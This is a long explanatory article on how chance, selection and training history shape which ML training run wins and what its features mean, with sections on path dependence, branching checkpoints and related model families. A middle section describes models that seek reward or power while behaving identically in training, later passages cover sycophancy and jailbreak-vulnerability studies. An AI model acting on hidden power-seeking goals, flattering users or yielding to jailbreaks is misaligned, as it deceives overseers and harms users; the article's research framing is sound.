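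Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models can fail even when both started from the same model, because fine-tuning can move them too far apart. The developer can check for this with little compute by testing models partway between the two, such as a weighted average of 75 percent run E and 25 percent run F. If these models score well below both originals, the developer should keep one of the originals.

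## When a feature is common among the winners by accident

Once a developer has kept a run, they usually want to know why it won. Suppose run D, the best of the four, also produces the longest answers. Length may be an incidental feature, one that goes with a high score in these four runs without causing it. The developer may nonetheless conclude that long answers raise the score and design the next recipe to encourage them.

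Anyone who wants to copy the success needs to know whether the feature is incidental. A developer who deploys run D unchanged may also need to know, if users ask for things the test did not cover.

### Four explanations

Long answers may raise the score, for instance because a model that writes out its working makes fewer mistakes. Something else may have caused both the length and the score. The length may have arisen in the same run as a useful feature, such as checking results. Or the association may be pure chance.

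In fine-tuning, the same cause can easily both improve a model's answers and change their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. A model that learns by imitating the teacher picks up this preference along with the arithmetic. If some runs train on more of the teacher's answers than others, the better runs will tend to show more of the teacher's style, even though rewording a wrong answer in that style would not make it right.

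### How easily chance produces a match

Suppose each of the four runs has some feature with probability one half, whatever its score. There are 16 equally likely patterns of presence and absence. In one, only the top two runs have the feature, and in another, only the bottom two do. So an unrelated feature separates the top two runs from the bottom two one time in eight.

A developer who checks 20 independent features of this kind should expect 2.5 such matches on average, and has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − (7/8)²⁰). If one of the 20 really affects the score and separates the two pairs half the time, the other 19 still produce an average of 2.4 accidental matches. Over many such searches, only about one match in six is real.

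Numerical features match even more easily. If answer length is unrelated to score, each of the six possible pairs of runs is equally likely to have the longest average answers. The top two of four runs therefore have either the two longest or the two shortest average answers one time in three. The smallest training log that Huang searched contained 672 figures. If none of them were related to the score, about 224 would still separate the top two of four runs from the bottom two.

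Real features overlap. For example, longer answers also tend to contain more headings and more caveats. This overlap doesn't change the expected number of matches, but it makes them come in clusters, so three matching features may all result from the same accident.

Adding runs quickly reduces this problem. The last column gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that reaches a p-value of 0.05 when the feature and the score are both roughly normal.

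| Runs | Chance that an unrelated yes-or-no feature separates the top half from the bottom half | Expected matches among 20 features | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1 in 128 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

With five runs, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A feature whose true correlation with the score is 0.5 would pass that threshold only about one time in eight. But if the developer tests 20 independent features, all unrelated to the score, at least one will pass 64 percent of the time, and the strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.9. A developer who searches this many features across five runs should therefore expect to find a strong correlation even if none of them is related to the score.

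### What choosing the best run does to a feature

If a feature has correlation ρ with the score and both are roughly normal, the best of k runs exceeds the average run on that feature by

ρ · c(k) standard deviations

on average, where c(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For ρ = 0.1 and four runs, this is 0.1 standard deviations. The winner's actual value scatters around that figure with a standard deviation of about one. The winner is thus above average on the feature 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a run picked at random. A developer would have to examine the winners of nearly 400 separate choices before the average shift reached twice its standard error.

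The shift is small because the correlation is weak, and choosing from more runs increases it only slightly. Even in the best of 1,000 runs, the feature would exceed its average by only 0.32 standard deviations. Keeping many runs makes the effect of selection predictable. If someone trained 4,000 runs and kept the best 1,000, the average of the feature would rise by 0.13 standard deviations, with a scatter of 0.03.

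Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, named after George Price. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let z be the value of a feature and w a candidate's fitness, meaning its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w · Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when candidates with high values of z leave more descendants. Gardner calls this the selection term. The other term covers any difference Δz between a parent and its offspring.

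Suppose the answers from runs A to D average 200, 240, 210 and 350 words, for an overall average of 250. The developer keeps only run D, whose share rises from a quarter to the whole, so its w is 4 and the others have a w of 0. The covariance is 350 − 250, or 100 words. If further training shortens run D's answers to an average of 330 words, the other term is −20, and the overall average rises by 80 words.

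The covariance is 100 words whether long answers raised the score or were unrelated to it. Rice (2008) points out in *A stochastic version of the Price equation* that the equation is exact only after the outcome is known. To remove chance, Gardner replaces each w with its expected value over everything that could have happened. If length was unrelated to the score, each run had one chance in four of winning, so every expected w is 1 and the covariance is zero. But the developer sees only the actual outcome and can't work out the expected values from it.

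Even the expected covariance between a feature and winning would not isolate the features that improve a model. A feature can also covary with winning because the two share a cause or because the feature makes scores more variable. Suppose a feature doubles the spread of the scores without changing their average, and two of four runs have it. The winner will have the feature 62 percent of the time, because the developer keeps only the best run and ignores the runs that the feature made worse. Adding the feature to every future run would not raise the average score.

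### Drift and hitchhiking

Evolutionary biologists call the two kinds of accident genetic drift and hitchhiking. Neher (2013) defines genetic drift as random change in how common a gene variant is, which happens because some carriers leave more offspring for reasons they don't pass on. A variant hitchhikes when it spreads rapidly because it occurs alongside other genes that make its carriers very fit. Run D's long answers spread by drift if D won because the test questions happened to suit it, and by hitchhiking if D won because it checks its results.

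Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to several features at once and to the algorithms that train neural networks:

change = M · f + b + ξ

Here f measures how performance changes with each feature when the others stay fixed. M contains the variances and covariances of the features, b covers systematic influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise that averages zero. A useless feature has a slope of zero in f, but it still changes if it covaries with a useful one. Suppose checking results has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, and answer length has no effect on the score but has a correlation of 0.6 with checking. Length then has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, and the answer length of the best of four runs is expected to be 0.31 standard deviations above average.

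In laboratory yeast, hitchhikers are common. Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, measured how losing a gene or gaining extra copies of it affects growth, for about 80 percent of yeast genes. When they compared these results with mutations from evolving populations, on average only about 35 percent of the mutations were classed as beneficial. That figure may be too low, because the screen detected only five of eight genes in which beneficial mutations were already known. Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017), in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, tested 116 mutations from 11 evolved lineages and found that nearly 80 percent had no detectable effect on fitness.

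There is no reason to expect the same percentages in training runs. But even when yeast researchers grow about a billion cells in each competition to suppress drift, as Payen and colleagues did, they can't conclude that a mutation helped just because it appears in a successful lineage. A developer with four runs has even less basis for concluding that a feature helped because it is common among the winners.

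### The same accident inside one run

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times during a single run. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

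Suppose the model makes eight attempts, four of them correct, and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of opening with a greeting, whether or not it is correct. The push toward greetings is proportional to the number of correct attempts with a greeting minus the number of wrong attempts with one. These numbers differ in 73 percent of such groups, so the algorithm makes greetings more or less likely even though they had no effect on the reward.

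These random pushes average zero over many reruns, but a single run keeps whatever its own pushes add up to. Their total typically grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a real effect grows in proportion to that number. If attempts with a greeting were correct 55 percent of the time and the others 45 percent, the expected push would be less than a third as large as the random scatter after one group of eight attempts, but nearly three times as large after 100 groups. Longer training therefore favors features that matter, provided the model's habits don't change much in the meantime.

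Once an accidental preference exists, it may grow. Liang and colleagues analyzed a simple classifier in which every wording of an answer has its own adjustable weights. If the classifier starts with no preference among correct wordings and each update uses the exact average over all possible answers, it never develops a preference. Real training uses samples, which can create a small preference by chance. In their formula, the push toward a correct wording is proportional to its current probability. If "4" has a probability of 0.6 and "four" has 0.2, then "4" receives three times the push.

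Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO to natural selection in *Rate or Fate?* and reach a similar conclusion. In their simplified model, when several kinds of solution are equally correct, the one most probable at the start eventually takes over. An early accident could persist this way, although neither analysis shows how strong the effect is in a large language model.

Many features of a language model can become common among the winners by accident. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that when training rewards only the final answer, the text of the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from ordinary language without lowering the expected reward. The proof shows only that the reward does not prevent this drift, and how far the text moves depends on the run.

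### The behavioral selection model

Some researchers use selection to predict AI systems' motivations. Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model predicts that cognitive patterns (the pieces of reasoning or habit that shape an AI system's behavior) gain influence if the behavior they produce causes training or developers to select them. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical version of the idea, gives the simplest form, in which a pattern that correlates with high reward becomes more common during reinforcement learning.

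Several different patterns meet this condition. One model might want reward for its own sake. Another might want power in the long run and earn reward so that its developers will deploy it. A third might have only a bundle of habits that happened to work on the training tasks. All three could behave identically during training, so selecting for reward cannot distinguish between them, but they could act very differently once deployed.

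The blog post divides a model's attempts into those that reason about how to get reward and those that don't. Each approach has its own skill, which improves faster the more the model uses it. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it earns more from the start and the alternative improves slowly, or if it improves so much faster that it catches up. In the post's model, more varied training tasks favor reward-seeking if its skill transfers well between tasks.

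These results depend on untested assumptions, for example that practice at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help the model when it does seek reward. The post calls these assumptions possibly unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. Researchers would fine-tune small language models so that thinking about reward helps on some tasks, train them further with reinforcement learning, and measure whether the pattern spreads as predicted.

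The behavioral selection model suits a long reinforcement-learning run much better than a choice among a few finished ones. A long run contains many rounds of selection, so weak effects can add up, but choosing one of four runs is a single round. If a pattern has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, the model correctly predicts that the winner tends to have more of it than average, but the winner will have more only 54 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 84 percent. For the same reason, finding a pattern in the winner is little evidence that the pattern helped it win.

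Choosing among runs can also select only for traits that differ between them. If all four runs learned to seek reward to the same degree, the developer will deploy a reward-seeking model whichever one they keep. Reinforcement learning within a run has more variation to select from, because it can spread a pattern that first appears in only a few attempts.

### Equal scores, different models

An incidental feature may greatly affect how a model behaves in use even if it has no effect on the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Arbitrary details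 such as the seed can determine which of these models the procedure returns.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data make the wrong feature useful. They cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks improved test scores, so every good run would have learned to use them. But in an underspecified procedure, one run may rely on a misleading shortcut and another may not, and their scores do not show which. The team found such differences in every application they studied, including medical imaging and language processing.

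D'Amour and colleagues look for them with stress tests, which probe behavior that an ordinary test leaves out. A developer can score subgroups of the questions separately, use questions that differ from the training data in some known way, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether it does. If all the runs get worse by the same amount, the problem probably lies in the data or the task. If some get much worse and others don't, the procedure is underspecified. Jordan's image classifiers fit this description, since their true accuracy varied far more on sketches than on ordinary test images.

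Liang and colleagues show that even a preference among correct wordings can cause errors. Their classifier gives the wording with the highest total score, which adds a score for meaning to a score for style. If imitating a teacher has made the classifier prefer one wording strongly enough, it can give that wording on questions where that wording's meaning is wrong. They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier with perfect accuracy starts to make these errors even though all of the teacher's examples are correct.

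A developer should not dismiss run D's long answers just because they turn out to be irrelevant to the benchmark, since they may still annoy users or raise costs.

### Separating cause from accident

A developer can change only the feature, or train new runs and see whether the association appears again. The two tests rule out different explanations.

| Why the feature went with the score | Change only the feature | Train new runs and compare them |
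|---|---|---|
| It raises the score | The score changes | They go together again |
| Something else caused both | No change | They go together again |
| It came along with a useful feature | No change | They go together only if the two features remain linked |
| Chance | No change | No association |

Answer length is easy to change in a finished model, so the developer can ask run D for short answers to the same 1,000 questions. Because the same weights produce both sets of answers, luck in training cancels out. If the instruction changes whether the answer is right on only 40 questions, the change in score has a standard error of about 0.6 points (√40 questions out of 1,000). The developer should also ask another run for longer answers, since a feature may help one model and not another.

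A request for brevity may change more than length, for example by making the model reason less. To help detect such side effects, the developer could give run D a dummy treatment, which is an equally intrusive instruction that leaves length alone, such as a request for a different layout. The developer would then check whether the score falls as much as it does with the request for brevity.

Dummy treatments are useful in training too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments with a mathematics model from the Qwen family. Training with correct rewards raised its score on a set of problems by 29.1 points, but training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random-reward run for comparison, a developer might have credited the whole gain to the information in the correct rewards. Random rewards helped models from the Llama and OLMo2 families little or not at all, and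 researchers still disagree about why they worked on the Qwen model.

Some features, such as an odd stretch early in training, can't be changed in a finished model. To test one, the developer has to train new runs and decide at random which of them get the feature. Random assignment breaks any link between the feature and other features that help, or causes that produce both the feature and good results. If four of eight new runs get the feature and it has no effect, the chance that those four turn out to be the best is 1 in 70. With so few runs, though, only a large effect is likely to show up.

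A feature that appears alongside a useful one can also be useful. Yeast populations that grow with little sulfate often gain extra copies of *SUL1*, a gene for absorbing it, and usually of the neighboring gene *BSD2* as well. The DNA alone couldn't show whether *BSD2* helped or was copied only because it is next to *SUL1*. Payen and colleagues added *BSD2* to a strain that had extra copies of *SUL1* only, and the strain's growth advantage rose from 37.7 to 43.8 percent.

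They also tested whether their screen could predict new results. When yeast could not evolve extra copies of *SUL1*, mutations appeared in other genes that the screen had predicted but earlier experiments had not shown. A developer can run a similar test by writing down, before training more runs, which feature should distinguish the better runs and whether those runs should have it or lack it. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to performance has a 1 in 16 chance of marking exactly the top two of four new runs as predicted. Of the 2.5 accidental matches expected from the first search, an average of 0.16 would pass this test.

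A feature may matter even if changing it alone has no measurable effect. In *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations*, a study of evolved yeast, only one or two mutations per strain clearly raised fitness on their own, however many the strain carried. The rest may have been hitchhikers, but some may have had effects too small to measure, or may have helped only in combination with others. Similarly, if long answers help only a model that also checks its results, lengthening run A's answers will do nothing, while shortening run D's will lower its score.

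## How a run's early history shapes its final behaviour

Many of a run's features, useful or incidental, first appear early in training. Whether they last until the end depends on how much the order of events during training affects the final model.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes early in a run can alter how the finished model handles unfamiliar situations, and we can learn a lot about the finished model by studying a half-trained one. When it is low, runs produce models that behave similarly despite such changes, and late training often replaces what the model learned early on.

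Path dependence may be high because an early feature can make a later one unnecessary. Training strengthens a feature only while that reduces the remaining error, so once a model handles part of a task by a crude method, training does little to strengthen a better method for the same part. Path dependence may also be high because the task has several stable solutions, each of which survives small disturbances. It may be low if a sudden reorganization such as grokking wipes out early mechanisms, or if the task has only one good solution.

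Hebbar and Hubinger ask how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how well one finished run predicts another. They don't say whether path dependence is high or low in practice, and they leave open whether the two kinds of predictability occur together. A developer with a few runs needs a different plan for each combination of the two.

| | Finished runs are alike | Finished runs differ |
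|---|---|---|
| Half-trained model predicts the finished one | Train one run and test it early | Test several runs halfway and finish the best |
| Half-trained model doesn't predict it | Train one run and test it at the end | Finish several runs and test them at the end |

One commenter on the post objected that agreement across seeds does not prove low path dependence, because almost every seed may lead to the same result while a simple deliberate change reliably leads to another. In the commenter's example, a small network separates groups of points. Penalizing large weights for about the first 100 steps changed where the network drew the boundary, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. Someone replied that this is a question of definition, since the path still makes no difference among ordinary runs. Another commenter suggested that path dependence is low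 for loss but moderate to high for specific behaviors, and most of the later evidence fits this.

### Copying a run partway through

The most direct test is to copy a run partway through and finish the copies separately. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished each with its own data order and random alterations of the images. They tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two copies' final weights. They counted the copies as having reached the same solution if every mixture's error was less than 2 percentage points above the copies' average.

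When Frankle and colleagues copied the networks at the very start of training, all but the smallest network failed this test, and some mixtures did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 passed if it was copied after 1.5 percent of training, and ResNet-20 passed after 3 percent. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed 16 percent and ResNet-50 needed 20 percent. Late copies also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and gave every copy a full-length run after the split. The results were the same.

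In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained identical copies of a network with all other randomness removed, and disturbed one copy's weights once by a chosen amount. Near the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Later it was not, although a large enough disturbance could still separate networks that ordinary training noise could not. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, but in some cases a language model's later pretraining checkpoints were less stable than its earlier ones.

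A barrier of high error between two models can also mean that they rely on different cues. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while those trained without it relied on the picture. A barrier separated the two kinds even after the researchers matched up their internal units. Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a network on the same side of such a barrier, so a network that has learned to use the box may keep using it after fine-tuning on images where the box doesn't help.

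### What different seeds agree on

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the PolyPythias seeds at each model size. At each position in a text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two runs gave to every possible next token s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s))

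It is zero when the two runs agree exactly, and it grows as they differ.

The divergence between runs hardly changed for the first 16 steps. From then until about step 256, the runs became much more alike as they all learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and moved sharply apart. For the rest of training, well over 100,000 steps, they slowly became more alike again. The larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart.

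By the end, the runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. The largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, and the early phases happen partly while the step size is still rising, so the timing may differ in other training setups.

Runs agree more on coarser measures. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They could explain up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' word predictions by how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. All the models went through the same phases. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found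 a shared sequence of phases across four data orders. Both results are compatible with the divergence on rare tokens, because runs can pass through the same phases and still learn different details.

Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence, shows a similar split between averages and details. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on 240 short moral accounts. It inserted a verdict as the model's first answer, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

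Most lineages already gave in to pressure before post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The average amount they gave in typically changed by 11 percentage points, up or down, between the pretrained model and the released one. But pretraining checkpoints were little help in predicting which accounts the released model would give in on. In the three lineages that Huang and Cai examined most closely, adding a pretraining checkpoint's results under pressure to its answers without pressure reduced the prediction error by at most 15 percent. For the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B, the reduction was 53 percent with the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 92 percent with the checkpoint after preference training.

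This pattern depends on the type of post-training. For five models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the pretrained model removed between 33 and 94 percent of the error.

### How long the effect of initialization lasts

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly while its accuracy on new data still depends heavily on its initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall size of the initial weights, with ten seeds for each size. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with small steps and batches of 128 images. Every group got more than 99.5 percent of the training images right, but accuracy on new images averaged 85.0 percent with the smallest initial weights and 58.6 percent with the largest.

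Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Three other optimizers (Adam, AdamW and Muon) reduced it to between 4 and 5 points, and a standard well-tuned recipe removed it.

Das and colleagues argue that the effect of initialization fades with the accumulated strength of the updates, and not with the number of epochs. For plain gradient descent they measure this as

T = (1/b) · Σ η²

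where b is the number of images per batch, η is the step size, and the sum covers every update. Steps ten times as large multiply T by 100, while going from 300 to 5,000 epochs multiplies it by only about 17. Larger batches reduce T twice over, because they also mean fewer updates per epoch.

Their results roughly match the formula. Going from batches of 16 to batches of 128 divides T by 64, and making the steps ten times as large slightly more than makes up for that, so the formula predicts roughly equal gaps in accuracy when both change together. The gap was 22.8 points with batches of 16 and the original small steps, and 23.8 points with batches of 128 and steps ten times as large. With both step sizes multiplied by ten, the gaps were 9.7 and 8.1 points.

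A penalty on large weights, combined with moderately large steps, cut the gap from 26 points to 0.3. The strength of this path dependence therefore depends on the whole training recipe. The 26-point gap is not an estimate of ordinary luck, though, because the initial weights differed in size far more than they would between seeds.

### Goals that persist from an earlier stage

In reinforcement learning, an early training stage can leave a preference that the later stage never rewarded. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. An agent that had trained on a blue diamond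 and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

Latent policy gradients is a method developed to predict such preferences. In its simplest form, the method assigns a value to every color and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its color and shape until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0, and all features learn equally fast.

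| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that has already trained on a red diamond gives red a value of 1, so the red cross starts halfway to the target. The cross shape then gains only half as much value as it would in a new agent. This is how an early feature can make a later one unnecessary, as Hebbar and Hubinger proposed. Reversing the order of the two red goals also reverses the final preference between diamonds and crosses. The real agents showed the same patterns, and order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a color or shape.

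Brown and Young fitted the full method to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 88 percent of the clear cases. Accuracy fell to 77 percent when the method used only the last stage, but only to 87 percent when it used every stage and ignored their order. The earlier goal thus mattered a great deal, but its position in the sequence mattered little overall. Each agent had a single seed, so any one agent's preferences may partly reflect luck.

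### Equal scores before the next stage

A difference from earlier training can also stay hidden until further training brings it out. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent more, from a different source. One branch used ordinary web text, another mathematics, and a third safety text that described harmful requests and criticized unsafe answers. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, they scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

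The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The preferences concerned helpfulness, and the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. When Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, both branches learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate again fell further in the web branch, by 16.9 points compared with 6.1 in the safety branch.

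In this case the most recent material mattered most. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 when it came first. The advantage also shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training, from about 9 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training to 3 points (standard deviation 4.5 across seeds) after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion.

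The main experiment used three seeds for fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, but did not vary the seed for training on the 500 million tokens, so chance in that stage could explain some of the gap. Lu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with a second model, Pythia-1B, although its branches were less evenly matched after fine-tuning. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment about harm.

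A developer choosing a checkpoint for further training should compare the candidates after that training, or at least after a trial version of it. The trial must be long enough to reveal late changes in ranking, because the safety branch started slightly behind the web branch on refusals and overtook it only during DPO.

### Branching against rerunning

Branching from a saved checkpoint costs less than training again from the start, but the branches share all the luck that came before the split. The variance among full reruns has two parts:

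variance among reruns = variance from luck before the split + variance from luck after it

Suppose true performance has a standard deviation of 1 point among full reruns and 0.4 points among branches that split from the middle of one run. Luck after the split accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 1, and luck before it for 0.84. If the developer estimates the recipe's average performance from four branches of one run, the standard error is √(0.84 + 0.16/4), or 0.94 points. This is only slightly better than the 1 point from a single full run. Two branches from each of two separate runs reduce the standard error to 0.68 points, and four full runs reduce it to 0.5.

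Shared luck helps when the developer wants to test a change that comes after the split, such as a new fine-tuning dataset. Both versions start from the same checkpoint, so the earlier luck cancels out unless it affects them differently. The gap between one branch of each version has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, compared with 1.41 for two full runs. The developer would need about six full runs of each version to match the precision of the two branches. But the result applies to that one checkpoint, and in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the effect of the same DPO training depended on what the checkpoint had trained on last.

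Branches can also show whether an early lead is likely to last. The developer makes several copies of both the leading run and its rival, then finishes training each copy on a new data order. If the leader's copies nearly always finish ahead, the lead was already fixed at the split. If the results are mixed, it is too early to drop the rival. A lead can also become permanent because the developer stops the other runs, as in successive halving.

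### Choosing where to branch

The best place to branch a run to test a change in training is just before the change takes effect. To learn how much the recipe's results vary by chance, a developer needs full reruns, or branches from a point early enough that they vary almost as much as full reruns do.

1. Choose the behavior that matters, such as refusals or answers on one type of question, and not the loss.
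2. Take one run with saved checkpoints and pick several points to test, for example soon after the start, halfway, before the last change of data, and before fine-tuning.
3. Train two or three copies from each point with new data orders, and take every copy through all the later stages.
4. Count the questions on which the copies of one checkpoint give different answers. Two copies yield only one difference in score, but on a 1,000-question test they yield 1,000 comparisons of answers.
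5. Compare this count with the disagreement between two full reruns, and with the disagreement between two sets of answers from the same model.
6. Branch at the latest point where the copies disagree about as much as full reruns do, and repeat the comparison from a second run if the budget allows.

These trials are expensive, so a developer would usually run them on a smaller model and accept that the larger one may settle at a different time.

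Suppose full reruns disagree on 30 percent of questions, copies branched 10 percent of the way through training disagree on 29 percent, and copies branched halfway disagree on 18 percent. Branching at 10 percent captures nearly all the chance variation but saves only a tenth of the compute. The savings are much larger for a behavior that takes shape in post-training, as the particular failures in the sycophancy study seem to, because the developer can branch at the end of pretraining. That study compared different post-training methods, not repeated runs of one method, so the developer would still need to check how much the failures vary by chance alone.

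## Comparing model families that share ancestors

Models fine-tuned from the same base model share a pretraining run, including its data, architecture and chance effects. Twelve models from three families therefore provide much less evidence than twelve unrelated models.

### How many independent models there are

Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family, which equals the share of the variance in scores that lies between families. If every family has m models, the average over all n models has a larger variance than it would for independent models. Statisticians call the factor by which it grows the design effect:

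design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

effective number of models = n / design effect

For twelve models in three families of four, with ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective number of independent models is about 3.5. An error bar computed as if all twelve were independent is too narrow by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8. Adding more models from the same three families cannot raise the effective number above 3/0.8, or 3.75. Adding a fourth family of four models would raise it to 4.7.

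Shared ancestry also makes a feature more likely to match the scores by chance. Suppose twelve models come from three families of four, and only the models in one family write long answers. Those four also have the highest scores. If length is unrelated to score, the chance of this match is one in 495 when the models are independent, but closer to one in three when whole families tend to score high or low together.

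The correlation differs from one measurement to another, so a developer can't look up a single value of ρ for model families.

### What models inherit from one pretraining run

When a recipe has only one pretraining run, nobody can tell whether two related models agree because of their data or because of that particular run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

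The study started from the 75 largest models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained for DataDecide, with three seeds for each of 25 pretraining datasets, here called recipes. It then ran the same safety training twice from each base model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of non-refusal rates, prompt by prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. They corrected for this with

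corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The first, third and fourth rows cover all 25 recipes, and the other rows come from extra experiments on one of those recipes.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.984 |
| Recipe, seed and safety data, but not the run | 0.844 |
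| Recipe and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |
| Pretraining run, but not safety data | 0.558 |
| Recipe only | 0.470 |

Using separate pretraining runs lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also using different pretraining data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three main figures were in the same order in all 25 recipes. One recipe also showed a similar gap between shared and separate runs at 150 and 300 million parameters.

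Even unrelated models give similar results here, partly because some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none. To remove this shared pattern, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 ways of presenting it, and subtracted the average effect of each request and each presentation. The correlation was then 0.946 between models from the same run, 0.421 between models that shared only the recipe, and 0.365 between models that shared neither.

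For the second row of the table, Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. The reruns used the same data order, and their initial weights matched the original's bit for bit. Models built on the reruns agreed with one another, and with models built on the original run, only slightly more than models from different seeds did. In a separate test, runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order showed no detectable extra agreement. Three other runs with identical settings had slightly different weights after the first training step. A developer who wants to keep a model's pattern of refusals must therefore save its weights, because rerunning the training with the same seed will not reproduce that pattern.

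A model's pattern of refusals can identify which pretraining run it came from. When Chang and colleagues matched each model to the one with the most similar refusals, they found its sibling from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98 percent of the time. The most effective way of presenting requests was the same for both siblings in 67 percent of pairs, compared with 27 percent for pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

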